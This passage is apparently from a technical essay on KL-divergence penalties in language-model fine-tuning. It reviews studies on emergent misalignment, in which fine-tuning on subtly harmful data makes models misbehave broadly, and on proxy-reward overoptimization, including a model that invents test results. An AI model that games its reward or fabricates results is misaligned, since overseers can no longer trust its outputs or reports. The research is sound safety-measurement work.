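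Measuring the KL per token can show whether it is concentrated where training was meant to change the model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to correct or withdraw false claims, using rewards computed from the original model's internal activity. The trained model made 10% fewer unsupported claims even without the separate system that prompts it to correct itself. They measured the KL per token within claims that a checker found supported or unsupported.

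| Text written by | KL direction | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Forward | 0.0127 | 0.0166 | 31% |
| Trained model | Reverse | 0.0151 | 0.0187 | 24% |

(The paper's main text gives the difference as 10–20%, but these figures come from its appendix.) The change fell more heavily on unsupported claims, though the gaps are smaller than the standard deviations across answers, which range from 0.007 to 0.012. Only about a quarter of the trained model's claims were unsupported, so if supported and unsupported claims are equally long on average, about 71% of the KL within claims fell on statements that needed no correction.

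### How humanlike the reference is

Even a KL of exactly zero shows only that the policy matches the reference. If $h$ is the distribution of replies that people would give, the policy's KL from people splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, h) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{h(y)}\right]$$

Training logs contain the first part. Nobody can compute the second, because nobody has a formula for $h$.

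In the earlier survey on income inequality, four policies got 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people's answers. A reference model might recommend the most popular one 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. If the model being trained were identical to this reference, its KL would be zero from the reference but 0.47 nats from the respondents. If training then made it match the survey exactly, its KL from the reference would rise to 0.92 nats, so the penalty would discourage a change that made the model's answers more like people's.

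Real references are already some distance from human writing, because developers often fine-tune them on text from other models. Some also move during training. Prasad and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned Gemma and replaced the reference with the current policy every 192 steps, so the KL in their penalty was not even the distance from that starting model. (The KLs in the table above are.)

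A pretrained model would approximate human text more closely, but web pages record what people publish. They are weaker evidence of how people would answer a private question or carry out a long task.

### Evidence that staying close helps

KL is still useful for some predictions. In *RL's Razor*, it predicted forgetting better than any measure of weight change. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning had much lower KL from their starting models than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. On mathematics, reinforcement learning mainly shifted words that direct an argument, such as "But" and "So", while supervised fine-tuning also shifted many words unrelated to the task.

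A more direct test concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers. In some runs they added a penalty of 0.1 times the KL between the model and its original version, which they presumed safe. A language model judged answers to 24 general questions and to held-out questions on the training subject. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

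| Training data | General, no penalty | General, KL penalty | Same subject, no penalty | Same subject, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty cut misaligned answers to general questions by 90% to 92% but cut those on the training subject by only 31% to 62%, so it did more than slow all learning equally. The code computed the KL only on the fine-tuning data, yet misaligned answers to unrelated questions also fell. This is the best reason to think that a KL constraint on narrow data can preserve behavior elsewhere, although each figure comes from a single run.

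The same penalty kept the model from learning a harmless task. Kaczér and colleagues redefined the arithmetic operators and trained the model to simplify expressions under the new meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the penalized model stayed at 0% or 1%. The penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, where the model scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without it. Mixing in 5% of carefully selected safe examples reduced emergent misalignment slightly more than the KL penalty did, and the model still learned both the narrow harmful tasks and the new operators.

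The protection may not last, either. Kaczér and colleagues cite later work in which a little further training without the penalty brought the misalignment back. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is sensitive to minor properties of the data. Its models seemed to recover almost immediately when trained on a few good examples, but much of that effect came from differences in response length.

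### Chi-squared divergence and visited states

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes two changes to the usual penalty, one of which is to replace KL with the chi-squared divergence. This divergence equals Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient minus 1.

They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of $r$ under the reference. With each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference, they prove that

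$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

For the act that went from one in a million to one in a hundred, $\chi^2$ is about 100, even though the KL is only 0.08 nats. If $r$ = 0.9, the proxy reward has to rise by more than 4.4 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement in the true reward.

The chi-squared divergence also limits how much the average reward can rise, which Kwa and colleagues found that KL does not do when the reward is heavy-tailed. If the reward has a finite standard deviation σ under the reference, its average can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In the last row of the heavy-tail table, where the KL is 0.0003, $\chi^2$ is about 100 million.

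The objective that Laidlaw and colleagues derive still penalizes harmless style more than invented test results. It penalizes $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which is 10 for the invented test results and about 140 for the nine fixed choices of wording in a 500-token reply. The penalty for style is therefore 14 times as large, compared with 120 times under KL.

Their other change is to compare how often the two policies visit each situation, rather than which actions they choose there. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy reward put weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference took similar actions at each step, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

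| Penalty | Glucose control, true reward (thousands) | RLHF, true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL over actions | −73.4 | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Chi-squared over actions | −74.8 | 16.94 ± 0.07 |
| KL over visited states and actions | −48.9 | same as over actions |
| Chi-squared over visited states and actions | −47.6 | same as over actions |
| Reference policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |

In the glucose task, nearly all the improvement came from measuring divergence over visited states instead of actions, and replacing KL with chi-squared added little. In single-turn RLHF, each reply counts as one action, so the two measurements are the same. Chi-squared scored only 0.13 points higher than KL there on a gold reward model, and its results varied less between seeds. A model that uses tools over many turns is closer to the glucose case, because small changes in its commands can lead it into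 very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network to estimate divergence over visited states, and this estimation would be harder for long stretches of text.

### What to report beside KL

Anyone reporting a KL figure should name the reference model and state how developers trained it and whether they replaced it during the run. If they did, the KL from the original model is more useful. Gao and colleagues' warning against using KL to compare how hard different methods have optimized also applies here.

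Reports should also break the KL down by type of prompt. After the safety training in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), the KL stayed high throughout replies to safety prompts and very low on general ones, as its developers intended. A single average over both would have hidden this difference. For each type, the highest 1% of whole-reply log ratios is worth reporting with the mean, and someone should read those replies, since many will differ only in formatting.

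Samples from the policy may not reveal abilities it has lost, so *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) measures drift with the forward KL, averaged over the reference model's outputs.

It is better to count harmful acts than to infer their rate from any divergence. If 300 replies contain none, the true rate on such prompts is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 replies, and one in a million would take about three million. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tries to avoid needing so many replies by exaggerating fine-tuning's change to the model until failures are common enough to count, then extrapolating back. Across six fine-tuned versions of one model, failure rates followed roughly the same curve when plotted against KL. The paper uses KL to choose where to measure, but warns that KL can't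 guarantee the extrapolation is accurate.

Supporting a claim that a model is humanlike also requires data from people, such as the answers to the inequality survey. Developers should compare the reference with those data too, because a policy that matches its reference perfectly differs from people in all the ways the reference does.
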